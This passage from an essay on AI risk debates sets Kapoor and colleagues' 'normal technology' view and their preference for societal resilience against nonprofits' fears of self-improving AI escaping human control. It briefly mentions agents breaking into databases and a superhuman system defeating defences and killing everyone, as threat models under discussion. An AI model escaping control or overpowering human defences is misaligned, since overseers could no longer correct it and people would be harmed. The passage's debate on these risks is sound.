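Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. Their position develops *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species. In medicine, for instance, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The researchers would ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

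They do not dismiss the risks. They favour a broad set of defences, including aligning AI models with human intentions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want protections that still work when people who would misuse a dangerous model have access to it. The 2023 sentence listed AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, and this proposal fits the comparison with pandemics better. Governments try to keep nuclear materials away from most of the world, but they prepare for pandemics by detecting outbreaks early and being ready to treat the sick.

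The bottleneck argument seems stronger for benefits than for harms. A new drug has to pass trials before patients can take it, whereas an agent breaking into a database needs no approval. Physical and organisational obstacles would still slow some attacks, including attempts to make biological weapons, but defenders can't count on regulation or professional caution to stop someone who ignores both.

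The nonprofits and Kapoor and colleagues also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The nonprofits fear that AI will soon improve itself without human help and get out of control. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously enough to test for it, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This result applies to AI in 2026 and doesn't show a lasting limit, so they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

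The case for resilience is easiest to make for disasters that leave a functioning society behind. Better backups help after a cyberattack, and vaccine factories help during an epidemic. Such measures may also stop a smaller disaster from growing into an extinction. But someone who shares Yudkowsky's view expects a superhuman system to defeat those defences at the first attempt and leave nobody alive to improve them.
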